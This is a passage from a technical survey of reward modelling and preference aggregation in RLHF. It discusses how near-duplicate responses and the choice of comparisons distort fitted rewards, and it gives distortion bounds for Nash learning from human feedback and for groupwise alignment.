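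Near-duplicates can change pairwise estimates in the same way. If the developer adds one exact copy of c and people again compare all pairs equally often, comparisons with c or its copy make up a larger share of the data, and the fitted difference between a and b rises from 0.18 to 0.39. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with pairwise comparisons, adding a near-copy can change the fitted rewards by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the copy becomes more exact. Their solution weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its copy then together get roughly the weight the response had alone.

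Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted estimators on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of annotators who cared about food, art and romance to different degrees. The standard estimator gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after they added near-duplicate descriptions. The weighted estimator gave roughly the same rewards both times. They do not claim to know how common such near-duplicates are in real datasets.

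The choice of comparisons matters even more when a KL constraint limits the policy. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons are against a popular response c, which the reference model almost never produces, so the policy can only choose between a and b. The reward model fits the comparisons with c well but ranks b above a, although a's mean reward is far higher. The distortion grows exponentially with R. If the developer can choose pairs whose responses are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded for any R. They raise the same concern about the Arena leaderboard, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

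### Guarantees under weaker models

If the errors follow a known distribution other than Gumbel, such as a Gaussian, developers can fit the model for that distribution instead. For pairs, the proof of the d/n rate for the squared error works in much the same way, because the Gaussian loss is also convex and its curvature has a positive minimum over any bounded range of rewards. If the distribution is unknown, the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues still guarantees that the fitted rewards are in the right order, although the differences between them can be wrong. This guarantee holds only if each item has its own score, the errors are independent and identically distributed, and people compare all pairs equally often. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a probabilistic reward model that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

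Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They show that Bradley-Terry training is aimed at correct ordering, as is an alternative that uses ordinary binary classifiers. Correct ordering is enough for a policy that always picks the top-scoring response, but not for one trained with a KL penalty, which depends on the size of the reward differences. The pessimistic algorithms also need reward differences, because they weigh an estimated gain against its uncertainty.

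Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with the general preference model, which needs only win probabilities. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, counting a tie as half a win. Such a policy always exists if policies can choose responses at random, even when preferences form a cycle. Wu and colleagues' offline theorem for general preferences covers learning a KL-penalised version of this policy from pairwise comparisons.

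When rewards do exist but differ between people, the Nash policy also achieves the lowest possible distortion. For any rewards u and v between 0 and R,

sigmoid(u - v) - 1/2 ≤ u/4 - m × v, where m = (sigmoid(R) - 1/2)/R.

Let u be a person's reward for a response from the Nash policy and v their reward for a response from the policy with the highest mean. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the average of the left side is at least zero. The best mean reward is therefore at most 1/(4m) times the Nash policy's, which matches the lower bound above. Gölz and colleagues prove this for pairs, including pairs taken from longer rankings, and it holds for any distribution of comparisons that includes every pair. When the two responses in each pair are independent draws, they also prove an upper bound for standard RLHF without a KL constraint. It is the square of this factor, about 5.5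 for R = 4.6.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares RLHF with the Nash approach on synthetic preferences. With two options, the RLHF policy almost always chose the majority's favourite, but when a third was added, it almost always chose the other of the original two. The Nash approach chose the majority's favourite nearly every time in both cases.

But the Nash policy does not recover the mean reward either. In the example, it picks b when the only options are a and b, because b wins 55% of the comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to do better when the developer knows which groups each user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. Its algorithm learns one policy that can respond differently to different users.

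They prove for pairwise comparisons that, within every group, no single fixed distribution over responses beats the learned policy by more than a small margin. With m responses, T people and a group making up a share p of the population, the margin is of order sqrt(m/(Tp)), ignoring logarithms and a term for the KL limit. This result assumes nothing about rewards. If each person also follows the Bradley-Terry model, every group gets the same distortion bound as the whole population under Nash learning, and a group whose members share a favourite response can do almost as well as possible.

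Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst distortion in any group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. In the example with a and b, a developer who could tell the groups apart would give a to the minority and b to the majority. The mean reward would then be 3, compared with 2 for always choosing a and 1 for always choosing b.
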